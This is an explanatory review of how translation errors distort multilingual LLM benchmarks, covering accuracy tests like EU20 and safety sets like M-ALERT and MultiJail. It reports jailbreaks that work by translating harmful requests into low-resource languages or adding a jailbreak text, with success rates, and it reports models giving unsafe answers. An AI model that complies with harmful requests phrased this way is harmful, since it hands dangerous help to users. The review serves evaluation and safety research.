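| Translation error | −5.6 to −7.5 | −6.1 to −10.7 |
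| Fault in the English original | −3.5 to −3.7 | −4.2 to −4.7 |

Translation errors had a statistically clear effect with all four sets of marks. Faults in the English had a smaller and less certain effect, and across all items it could have been zero. These faults were also rarer, so translation errors did more damage overall.

GPT-5.2 found a translation error in 63% of cases. These errors lowered scores on the affected cases by an estimated 6.8 points, and so lowered the average score by about 4.3 points (0.63 × 6.8). In the study, the models solved 73% of the items in English and 59% in translation, a difference of 14 points. On a rough calculation, translation errors explain about three-tenths of this gap. The rest could reflect the models' weaker command of the other languages, or errors that GPT-5.2 missed.

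Translation errors don't explain why the gap differs across the three benchmarks. ARC had the fewest marked errors in this sample but the largest gap, at 18 points, compared with 13 for MMLU and 11 for GSM8K.

These are correlations, and an item that is hard to translate may also be hard to answer. Taking the English result into account removes only part of that problem. An earlier study of Spanish MMLU, which Thellmann and colleagues cite, linked up to 60% of GPT-4's failures to translation errors. That share will probably grow as models improve, because stronger models make fewer mistakes of their own.

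When Thellmann and colleagues used the regression to predict scores without translation errors, each model gained about 1 to 4.6 points, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same. A translated benchmark can therefore still help a company choose between two models for Hungarian customers, but it is a poor measure of how much worse either model performs in Hungarian than in English.

### The audit of the full collection

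*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) checked all of EU20 automatically. It used xCOMET-XXL, which scored each translation on a scale up to 1, and a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote whether each item was free of errors.

| Benchmark | Task | Median xCOMET score, by language | Items with no error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Science questions | 0.97–0.98 | 72.6% |
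| MMLU | Exam questions | 0.83–0.94 | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that test truthfulness | 0.79–0.92 | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 0.80–0.90 | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.42–0.65 | 19.3% |

The percentages in the last column are almost certainly too high. The panel consisted of GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Large, the three systems that agreed least with the professional translators. The ranking of the benchmarks is more believable, because xCOMET ranks them in nearly the same order. The share of agreed meaning errors that the panel rated as major ranged from 74% in ARC to 88% in HellaSwag.

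Translation scores varied more by type of text than by language. German, Danish and Swedish had the best typical scores, at 0.87 to 0.88, and Latvian had the worst, at 0.75, but the gap between ARC and HellaSwag was much larger. HellaSwag items are long, and longer translations generally scored lower. Their answer options are also often sentence fragments, which DeepL seems to have translated poorly. For 327 of the 10,042 English items in HellaSwag's main test set, at least one translation had an empty answer option.

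The audit also found faults unrelated to wording, in the solved examples that testers often show a model before the real question. For ARC, the English examples match the difficulty of the question, but the translated ones mix easy and hard items, which might explain part of ARC's large gap. For HellaSwag, the translated examples came from the test questions, so a model could occasionally see the answer in advance. Thellmann and colleagues calculated that this could raise a score by at most 0.08 points and decided against repeating the tests.

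They also compared three translations of MMLU in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian. DeepL's scored highest on the xCOMET metric in every language, ahead of ChatGPT's and a Google translation that people had edited. DeepL's translation may be better than the edited one, or xCOMET may give higher scores to DeepL's style.

Retranslating a benchmark can help. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a system that spends more computing time on each item, for example by producing several translations and choosing or combining the best. Its versions of popular benchmarks in eight Eastern and Southern European languages scored better than existing translations, and its developers report that the new versions also measured models more accurately.

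### Four tests in 198 languages

EU20 covers only official EU languages, most of which have plenty of digital text. In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) machine-translated four tests into 198 languages. Their main finding was that multilingual datasets tend to overstate how well models do in low-resource languages, because the few they include are not typical.

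The tests, described in a 2024 preprint by Choenni and the same three colleagues, cover logical inference, paraphrases, cause and effect, and story endings. The originals exist in only 7 to 15 languages each. The researchers translated them with NLLB, an open translation model, and tested three multilingual models: XLM-R, BLOOMz and Aya-101.

The clearest example is BLOOMz on XCOPA, the cause-and-effect test, where guessing gives 50%. BLOOMz averaged 63.0% in the original test's low-resource languages, but 54.3% in a wider set of low-resource languages. The wider set suggested that the model had very little ability in such languages, less than the usual selection had suggested.

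Aya-101, however, did slightly better in the wider set on two of its three tests, so the size and direction of the bias depend on the model.

Poor translations could also have caused the lower scores, since NLLB is weaker in languages with little text. Choenni and colleagues found no meaningful link between translation quality and model performance. But they measured quality on 100 general sentences per language, not on the test questions, so poor translations remain a possible cause.

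Where professional translations existed, replacing them with machine translations changed accuracy by only 2.6 points on average, but scores in some languages changed much more. On XCOPA, XLM-R's score rose from 49% to 59% in Quechua and fell from 66% to 58% in Swahili. A researcher with only the machine translations would have concluded that the model was slightly better in Quechua than in Swahili.

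In a 2024 paper, the researchers called machine translation a valid alternative to human translation for test sets. They were more cautious by November 2025, when Rajaee and colleagues wrote that it was "not yet a fully reliable method", though too useful to ignore.

### M-ALERT and its three translators

Safety benchmarks face the same choice between cost and quality. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) introduced M-ALERT, which contains about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages: English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The prompts come from an English benchmark that sorts them into 32 categories of risk, such as theft, suicide and chemical weapons.

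The team first tried general language models as translators, including versions of Llama, but these often wrote in the wrong language or responded to the prompt instead of translating it. The team then used the translation systems Google Translate, Opus MT and TowerInstruct. A quality estimator scored the translations of each prompt, and the team kept the highest-scoring one. If every translation scored below a threshold, the team discarded the prompt. A second estimator and human reviewers checked the results.

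This is more careful than accepting one system's output, and short prompts like these are relatively easy to translate. But a general quality score doesn't specifically measure whether a translated request is still harmful. Discarding prompts could also bias the test if slang and insults, which are hard to translate, disappear more often than plain requests.

The results are now dated, since the models are from 2024 and early 2025. A judge model, LlamaGuard 3, classified the answers, and the table shows the percentage it labelled safe for five of the models.

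| Model | English | French | German | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| Mistral Small | 93.5 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| QwQ 32B | 97.6 | 98.3 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| Aya 23 8B | 68.8 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

Friedrich and colleagues called a model safe if at least 99% of its answers were safe, and none of the ten models they examined in detail met that threshold in all five languages. Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small had their lowest safety scores in English, largely because of prompts about propaganda. Llama 3.1 answered those prompts safely 55% of the time in English and at least 93% of the time in the other languages. The model may really have been more likely to write propaganda in English, but the translated prompts may also have been milder, or the judge stricter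 in English.

Comparing models can help to show whether a low score comes from a bad translation or from the model itself. On questions about tax crime, only 68% of Llama 3's Italian answers were safe, compared with at least 93% of its answers in French, German and Spanish. Llama 3.1, Mistral Small and QwQ answered the same Italian prompts safely at least 98% of the time, so the problem was probably Llama 3 rather than the translation.

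### How safety benchmarks get their prompts

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety. They call translation from English the dominant method, but by their counts it is usually mixed with other methods. Two benchmarks consist entirely of translations from English, eight entirely of text by native authors, and two entirely of synthetic text. The other 25 combine these sources.

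By the review's scoring, seven of the 27 safety benchmarks have substantially native text, 15 have a mixture and five have little or none. These numbers are approximate, because when the second author rescored part of the sample, the two sets of scores agreed only slightly better than chance on how much of the text was native.

A "mixed" benchmark can still be mostly translated text. PolyGuard, a collection of 1.91 million samples for training and testing safety filters, is 77% machine-translated. MultiJail, a much smaller set, contains 315 English prompts and their translations into nine languages.

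Mustafa and Wu scored benchmarks for involving the communities that speak a language. Review by some native speakers was enough to earn a point, and eight of the 27 safety benchmarks got zero. This score is the nearest thing in their work to a count of how many benchmarks disclose the quality of their translations, which they did not make.

When developers did measure translation quality, they sometimes found very high error rates. LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety benchmark, found errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. The rates fell to 12% and 3% after a language model adapted the items and people revised them.

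A translation model with safety training may also refuse to translate safety prompts or change their content, which is mostly not a problem with exam questions. SafetyBench, a Chinese and English test, found that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers, so it switched to Baidu Translate. A refusal is easy to notice, but an altered answer can stay in the benchmark and make the test easier. SafetyBench also left "Sensitive Topics" out of the comparison because the Chinese and English answers to political questions differed systematically.

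### From accuracy tests to safety tests

Some of the findings on accuracy tests should also apply to safety tests. The same software translates both, so errors in harmful prompts will be common too, although short prompts should contain fewer. Automatic checkers will miss many of these errors. A result for two or three low-resource languages is weak evidence about the hundreds that nobody has tested.

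A garbled translation usually lowers a model's score on an exam question, but it often makes the model look safer when the item is a harmful request. The loss of 6 to 8 points per faulty item therefore can't be used to correct safety scores.

Small translation error rates matter more in safety tests than in accuracy tests, because harmful answers are usually rare. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts in both English and Italian. If mistranslation turns another 2% of the Italian prompts into harmless requests that still sound dangerous, and the judge labels the model's helpful answers to them as harmful, the measured Italian rate will be about 4%, making the model look twice as dangerous in Italian. In an accuracy test, the same number of faulty items could lower a score of 70% by at most two points.

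Translation errors may also change how models rank against each other. If a translation omits a fact from an arithmetic problem, every model that tries to solve it is at a disadvantage. But if a translation makes a request unclear, one model may ask what the user means while another assumes the harmful meaning and answers, so the same error can raise one model's score and lower the other's.

Even a faultless translation can make a model seem safer than it is if the wording is more formal than the way people write. According to Mustafa and Wu, IndoSafety found that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in regional languages such as Javanese.

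Researchers could measure the effect of translation errors on safety scores by adapting the EU20 regression. T would again mark a translation error, while E would record whether the model answered the English prompt safely. M-ALERT already has the parallel prompts and English results. Marking the errors would take the most work, because people who know both languages would have to check whether each translated prompt still requests the same harmful thing.

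## The MultiJail prompts from 2023 to 2026

Researchers at Alibaba published MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages, in October 2023. They had native speakers translate the English originals. Others have since run the set on newer models, so the results show how the cross-lingual safety gap has changed. In 2023, leading models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. By 2026, the difference had nearly disappeared for most of the largest models. Some of the most extreme results turned out to come from mistranslated prompts.

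### The first results

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, took 15 English prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from a collection of attacks published by Anthropic. They told translators to preserve the prompts' original meaning. A separate group of native speakers checked a random sample of the translations, with a target pass rate of over 97%.

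The nine languages fall into three groups by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. High-resource languages have more than 1% of it and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. The models' answers were translated into English with Google Translate, and GPT-4 labelled each one safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). GPT-4 graded its own answers as well as ChatGPT's, but in a pilot its labels had agreed closely with those of human annotators.

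The table shows the unsafe rates.

| Group | Languages | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource | Arabic, Korean, Thai | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | 14.9% | 10.2% |

The English figures amount to two unsafe answers from ChatGPT and three from GPT-4. Unsafe rates also varied widely within the language groups. Among the low-resource languages, ChatGPT's rate was 28.3% in Bengali but 7.9% in Swahili, the same as in Vietnamese, a high-resource language. Without Bengali, the low-resource group would have had a lower average unsafe rate than the medium-resource group.

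Machine translation of the prompts did not create the gap. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate in languages other than English rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%.

Llama 2, another of the models tested, was no more likely to give unsafe answers in low-resource languages, even in 2023. Its unsafe rate was 1.7% in those languages and 2.2% in high-resource ones. But a third of its low-resource answers were invalid, so the rate may be low only because the model couldn't answer coherently.

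### What the 79% measured

The best-known figure from that time, a 79% success rate against GPT-4, comes from a different set of prompts. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported it after testing 520 requests from AdvBench, an English collection. Google Translate translated both the requests and the answers, and human annotators judged whether GPT-4 had complied, refused or given an unclear reply.

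| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| At least one of the four low-resource languages | 79% | | |

The 79% is the share of requests that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of the four languages. No single language came close to that figure. Four chances produce a higher figure than one, and if the results in the four languages had been independent of each other, the total would have been about 84%. The fair comparison is with other groups of four languages counted in the same way, and 79% is still far higher than the 22% for medium-resource languages and the 11% for high-resource ones.

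Most replies in Hmong and Guarani were unclear. Yong and colleagues didn't examine whether bad translations or GPT-4's weak command of the languages caused this. Better translations might have raised the compliance rate, the refusal rate or both.

Deng and colleagues also report 79% for GPT-4, but theirs is the share of MultiJail requests that drew an unsafe answer in at least one language after the researchers added a known jailbreak text. Without the added text, the share was 27%.

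### Thirteen newer models

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study of security-related requests in English and Korean, repeats the MultiJail test in an appendix. The team comes from Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data and tests models, and the Korea AI Safety Institute. It tested 13 models in all ten languages and collected 81,900 pairs of prompts and answers.

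Across all the models, the unsafe rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. The table shows each model's gap in percentage points. A positive number means the model was less safe in the low-resource languages.

| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 (see below) |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 |
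| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

Lee and colleagues count English as a high-resource language, while Deng and colleagues kept it separate. The 2023 gap was 11.5 points for ChatGPT and 7.2 for GPT-4 when English is counted as high-resource. The gap for OpenAI's models has therefore shrunk from several points to almost none.

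The figure for Gemini 3 Pro is uncertain because the appendix is inconsistent. The list of results gives +2.8, but the closing sentence puts all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within one point of zero. The 13 gaps in the list average 2.6 points, while the overall gap is 2.3. These should match if every model gave the same number of answers, and they would if Gemini's figure were between −1 and 0. This suggests that the closing sentence is right and the list is wrong. Excluded answers could also explain the mismatch, so the safest reading is that Gemini's gap was small and its exact size is unknown.

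The statistics in the appendix have other problems. Lee and colleagues report a p-value of 0.24 for the overall gap, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. A 2.3-point difference across tens of thousands of independent answers would have a p-value far below 0.001, so the test must have used far fewer units, perhaps prompts instead of answers. That would be reasonable, since answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, but a test with fewer units is less able to detect a real gap. The list also marks Qwen 3's gap of 1.5 points as statistically significant but not Llama 3.1's gap of 17.4, and it is hard to see how both could be right.

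With 13 models, ten languages and 315 prompts, 81,900 answers is exactly two per prompt for each model and language. The second answer could be a repeat, or it could come from a run with a jailbreak text like the one used in 2023. A jailbreak run would help to explain why the overall unsafe rates are higher than ChatGPT's were in 2023. Either way, a small gap between languages is compatible with a model that is unsafe in all of them.

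None of this casts much doubt on the main pattern, because the models differ so much. Eight of the 13 have a gap of zero or slightly below, and three have a gap of more than eight points. Two of those three, Llama 3.1-8B and EXAONE 3.5-7.8B, are small models from 2024, although Lee and colleagues describe all 13 as releases of 2025 or 2026. Age and size don't fully explain the pattern. Gemma-2-9B is also a small model from 2024 but has hardly any gap, and Mistral Large 3 has a gap even though it is recent and has 675 billion parameters.

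A smaller test supports the result for Llama 3.1-8B. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used 75 requests from the English benchmark HarmBench and machine translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. With only 75 requests, a model that answers unsafely 3% of the time would have about a one in ten chance of giving no unsafe answers in English. A judge model labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba ones.

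The note compares its 9.3% with the 79% from 2023 and says the drop is consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. That comparison is weak, because the model, the requests and the languages all differ, and the 79% includes any request that succeeded in at least one of four languages. Llama 3.1-8B also doesn't have a general weakness outside English, since its lowest M-ALERT score was in English.

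### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

An unsafe rate doesn't show why a model failed. A model might give more unsafe answers in Swahili because its safety training is weak there, because the language makes every request harder to recognise, or because a few prompts were mistranslated. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026).

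They used item response theory, a method from exam design. When many students take the same exam, the method can use the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. Here the students are models, the questions are MultiJail prompts, and a right answer is a safe one.

The study covers 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them the companies' smaller and cheaper versions. Zhang and colleagues ran most of the models at four settings, which differ mainly in how random the word choice is, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 3,150 prompts ten times, producing about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and its safe or unsafe verdicts matched those of two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time.

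The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ turns the result into a probability, as in the EU20 regression, with zero becoming 50%. Four of the quantities do most of the work.

| Symbol | Quantity | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | Model robustness | Model | How reliably the model gives safe answers |
| β | Prompt hardness | Prompt | How difficult the prompt is to answer safely in English |
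| γ | Language difficulty | Language | How much harder the language makes all prompts |
| τ | Prompt-specific gap | Prompt and language | How much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ predict |

δ adjusts for a particular model being stronger or weaker in a particular language, and α adjusts for how sharply a prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero, so English is the baseline for the other languages.

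Suppose a model has a robustness of 1.5, and a prompt about fraud has a hardness of 0.3 and an α of 2. The table adds the Swahili terms one at a time, with invented values.

| Version | Inside the square brackets | Times α | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 | 2.4 | 92% |
| Swahili, with language difficulty of 0.2 | 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Plus a prompt-specific gap of 1.0 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 0 | 50% |
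| Plus a model adjustment of −0.2 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | −0.4 | 40% |

Only four of the 52 points lost are due to Swahili in general. Most of the loss comes from something about this prompt in Swahili, so the sensible next step would be to have a Swahili speaker check the translation.

γ and τ are hard to tell apart because both make a prompt harder in a given language. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave most consistently across languages and assumed that their prompt-specific gaps were close to zero. They also assumed that most other gaps were small, unless the data strongly indicated otherwise.

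In tests on simulated data, the method for choosing anchors worked well when some prompts became harder in translation and others easier. When half of the prompts all became harder, it did worse than picking anchors at random. The method is therefore better at finding individual odd prompts than at detecting a fault that affects most of a translation. If a translator had made nearly every Bengali prompt more polite, the effect would probably appear in the model as an effect of Bengali itself.

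The prompt-specific gaps are real. Including them improved the formula's predictions of answers that weren't used to fit it, and estimates of the gaps from two halves of the data agreed closely. But a mistranslation would also produce a stable gap, because every model receives the same faulty prompt, so stability can't show whether the wording or the models cause the gaps.

### Models that fail more in English

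English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Anthropic's five. The configurations aren't independent, since most are the same model at different settings. Counting each model once, at its standard setting, gives six out of 16, about the same proportion.

Grok had the largest reversal. Its unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the versions that don't reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. OpenAI's models mostly followed the older pattern, with their highest unsafe rates often in Swahili or Javanese.

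One possible explanation is that Grok didn't understand the Bengali requests well enough to help. Zhang and colleagues had another model look for signs of this and found them in only about 2% of Grok's answers in the three low-resource languages. Removing those answers changed the unsafe rates by less than a percentage point. However, the check only looked for obvious failures to understand the language, so it would miss a model that half understands a request and refuses as a precaution.

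Another explanation is that the requests work best in English because people wrote them in English. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely because the reversal also appeared in XSafety, a set that used Google Translate, and because only some families of models show it. But XSafety also consists of translated English requests, so softened wording could affect both sets. The difference between families is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive. If a translation weakens a request, the results will barely change for a model that refuses both versions, while a more permissive model may look much safer in translation.

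Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know what causes the reversal, but it affects how to read the replication. Lee and colleagues put English in the high-resource group, so a model that fails often in English can have a gap near zero even if it is less safe in Bengali than in Italian.

### What the translations explain

Translation quality explained little of the overall pattern. Zhang and colleagues scored the translations with four automatic measures, including COMET, and compared the scores with the gap for each prompt. Better translations had slightly smaller gaps, but quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the gaps. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali then rated 945 translations, and their ratings had an even weaker link to the gaps.

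Most of the translations in MultiJail are good, so their quality hardly varies and can't explain much. Translation quality could matter more in a set that was machine-translated into languages the translation system handles badly.

MultiJail's translations were also less reliable than the original check suggested. The native speakers found fault with 11% of the 945 translations, rating 40 as poor or unintelligible and finding noticeable problems in another 66. Deng and colleagues had aimed for a pass rate of over 97%, though their checkers may have used a more lenient standard.

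Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the 50 largest gaps, where about two would be expected by chance. The Bengali translations changed a request about stealing a car to one about warming up a car, and selling illegal drugs to selling medicine. Both the Bengali and Chinese translations changed drugging someone's drink to drinking it.

Models answered the Bengali car prompt safely only 43% of the time. The judge may have marked innocent help as harmful. Or the models may have guessed the original meaning, because the request still mentioned the alarm, but helped anyway because the word that would have triggered a refusal was missing. Either way, this prompt alone adds almost 0.2 points to the average Bengali unsafe rate, as much as the whole gap that Lee and colleagues found for GPT-5.2.

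The car prompt also distorts one of the study's findings. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes such as theft, and suggest that models carry concrete ideas between languages less well than abstract ones. But seven of the 15 largest gaps come from this one prompt in seven languages. Among the 100 largest gaps, theft has the highest average of any category, at 4.0. Without those seven entries, its average falls to about 2.1, close to the bottom of the list. The English slang term for this kind of theft is probably hard to translate in general, so the high average may reflect that difficulty more than how models understand crime.

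Some prompts had large gaps despite perfect translations. Native speakers reviewed 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American social security numbers. In five of the 12, they also found a framing shift that made the request sound less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English. The numbers are small, and Zhang and colleagues treat culture as a plausible but unproven factor.

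Some of the English prompts are also a problem. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. Helping with that request is the right response in any language.

### Has the gap closed?

The gap between low-resource and high-resource languages has nearly closed for most of the largest models, at least on these prompts and in these languages. Results for smaller models are more mixed. GPT-5.2 has almost no gap in the replication, while the smaller OpenAI models in the item response study often do worst in Swahili or Javanese. Many people use the cheaper models, so results for a company's best model shouldn't be generalized to all its models.

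A 2026 review by Lemofouet and colleagues is less optimistic, describing a "persistent multilingual safety gap". The conclusions differ partly because much of the review's evidence concerns older or smaller models, including the 2023 results for GPT-4. The review also covers dangers that MultiJail doesn't test, such as requests that mix two languages in one sentence and harmful advice about local products in Hausa.

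The choice of languages matters even more. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are among the better-supported low-resource languages, with hundreds of millions of speakers for Bengali and tens of millions each for the other two. MultiJail includes none of the four languages behind the 79% figure, so the replication can't show whether the weakness Yong and colleagues found in Zulu or Hmong remains. Finding out would take a wider test, such as a separate study in 79 languages.

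### What a famous prompt set can still show

MultiJail has been public since October 2023, and most of its English prompts are older. Developers may have trained their models on the prompts, either deliberately or because the prompts were in text collected from the web. None of the 2026 studies shows that this happened, but none rules it out.

A developer could improve its model's score without using the prompts. In 2023 Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 examples of requests and suitable responses, about a third of them involving unsafe requests, and translate them into the nine other languages. Training ChatGPT on these 500 examples cut its average unsafe rate outside English from 10.2% to 4.0%. But in a related comparison, raising the share of unsafe requests in the training examples from zero to 30% lowered accuracy on two general language tests from 47% to 41%.

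That experiment shows that a small amount of training can remove much of the gap without the model memorising the test. But the training used the same ten languages as MultiJail, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model also became safer in other languages, such as Hausa or Lao. A developer who focused on the languages in well-known benchmarks would get a similar result.

Researchers can also fit their methods to a benchmark without training on it. One study in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues copies layers from a model with good safety training into a model that is better at a low-resource language, and measures the benefit on MultiJail. If researchers try several versions of such a method and publish the one with the best score, that score will somewhat overstate the method's benefit.

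A bad result on MultiJail is therefore more informative than a good one. If a model still gives unsafe answers to requests that have been public for three years, it has a real weakness, provided the translations are sound. This applies to Mistral Large 3's gap and to Grok's results in English. xAI is unlikely to have trained Grok to refuse these English prompts, since some versions failed on more than a third of them. A good result shows that a model handles these requests, but it may handle new ones less well.

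Training on the MultiJail prompts could also distort comparisons between languages. If a developer trained only on the English versions, the model would look safer in English and the measured gap between English and the other languages would widen, while training on all ten languages could hide a real gap.

The best check would be to write new requests that match the old ones in topic and difficulty and have the same kind of translators translate them. Suppose a model's unsafe rate on MultiJail is 2% in both English and Bengali. If its rate on the new requests were 3% in English and 12% in Bengali, the gap would have closed only for familiar requests. If both rates stayed near 2%, the improvement would probably be real. Keeping some prompts private makes such a check possible later. Lee and colleagues, for example, have released only 791 of the 1,235 tasks in their benchmark.

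The old prompts remain useful for comparing models over time. Correcting the mistranslations and removing the harmless requests would make future results more accurate, but no longer comparable with those from 2023. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting two scores, one on the original set and one on a corrected set. If a model's gap appeared only on the original set, the faulty prompts would be the likely cause.

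## A test in 79 languages and the problem of garbled text

MultiJail includes only three low-resource languages, too few to represent the hundreds in which people can now use AI models. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. When a model had answered a request safely in English, it answered the translated request unsafely 21.9% to 44.4% of the time on average, depending on the model.

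These rates seem to contradict the near-zero gaps that most of the largest models had on MultiJail. Part of the difference comes from how Migone counted failures, and garbled translations may explain some of the rest.

### How the test worked

Migone is vice president of research at Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data for AI. The company published results for ten models and 79 languages in December 2025, so the October 2026 paper very probably analyses the same answers.

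According to Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), the prompts came from five public collections, including MultiJail and HarmBench. They covered 14 kinds of harm, such as self-harm, hate and bad medical advice, and some were controversial or safe. Commercial software translated them from English, and Welo Data used human review and sampled checks to test whether the translations kept the meaning and harmful intent. An automatic grader then labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The test produced about 210,000 answers, or roughly 266 for each model in each language.

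Outside English, unsafe rates rose by 20 to 25 percentage points for some models, by about 15 for others, and by 6 to 9 for others still. The remaining models changed by less than 6 points because their unsafe rates were high in every language. Welo Data (2026) added in a press release that unsafe answers about hate and discrimination rose from under 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages.

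The company offers multilingual safety audits and advises businesses to commission them, so it benefits from alarming results. Migone's later paper is more careful than the company's publicity, and its main qualifications make the results less useful for marketing.

### Counting only what was safe in English

The usual cross-lingual safety gap subtracts one unsafe rate from another. Migone used a conditional measure instead:

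conditional rate = requests answered safely in English but unsafely in translation ÷ requests answered safely in English

The conditional rate leaves out requests that the model already answers unsafely in English, since an attacker doesn't need to translate them. But it can be well above zero even when a model is equally safe in both languages. This would happen, for example, if a model failed 100 of 1,000 requests in English and 100 in Lao, with the failures occurring at random in each language.

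| | Safe in Lao | Unsafe in Lao | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Unsafe in English | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The unsafe rate is 10% in both languages, so the gap is zero. The conditional rate is also 10%, because 90 of the 900 requests answered safely in English are answered unsafely in Lao. This rate does not count the 90 requests answered unsafely in English but safely in Lao.

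Real failures are less random than this, since some requests are hard to refuse in any language, but a model can still fail on one version of a request and not another. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in 59 languages, compared requests containing local names and details with otherwise identical generic ones. The two versions produced harmful answers about equally often, but only 40% to 45% of the requests that failed in either version failed in both. If each version failed on 100 of 1,000 requests, about 60 failures would be shared and each version would have about 40 of its own. The conditional rate would be about 4%, although neither version was safer.

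The conditional rate is useful for studying attackers, who can try a second language after a refusal. It is less useful for judging whether Lao speakers get worse protection than English speakers, because it leaves out the requests on which Lao speakers get better protection. Even for attackers, the fair comparison is with a second attempt in English. Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers to the MultiJail prompts were more uncertain in low-resource languages, so the result of a single run in those languages depends more on chance. Asking every English question twice and calculating the same conditional rate between the two runs would show how much of the result comes from trying again.

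When a model gives no unsafe answers in English, the gap and the conditional rate are identical, because there are no English failures to offset those that appear after translation. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Olmo, an open American model, gave unsafe answers to 0% of HarmBench requests in English and 13.7% after translation.

### Why nine of ten models changed rank

Migone estimated the conditional rate in three ways. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, although the underlying answers were the same.

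An invented example shows how this can happen. Models A and B each receive 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones. In English, A answers all 100 safely, while B safely answers all the easy ones but only ten of the hard ones. In Lao, A fails 10% of the easy requests and 50% of the hard ones. Of the requests B answered safely in English, it fails 15% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones in Lao.

| Requests counted | Model A | Model B | Looks safer |
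|---|---|---|---|
| Those each model answered safely in English | 26% | 21% | B |
| Those both models answered safely in English | 16% | 21% | A |
| As in the first row, but with easy and hard requests given equal weight | 30% | 38% | A |

Model B does worse on both kinds of request but scores better in the first row, because its failures in English removed most of the hard requests from its test.

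Close scores also make ranks unstable. The ten models' averages span 22.5 points, or 2.5 points per place if they are evenly spaced, so a small change in method can swap neighbouring models. Nine changes of rank could therefore mean a large reordering or only one-place moves. A company choosing a model shouldn't rely on a difference of two or three points.

### Garbled translations

Translation software sometimes produces broken or meaningless text, such as a phrase repeated ten times or a string of unrelated words. Migone calls this translation degeneracy. It is most likely in the languages with the least training text, where safety training should also be weakest, so it is hard to tell whether an unsafe answer results from garbled translation or weak safety training.

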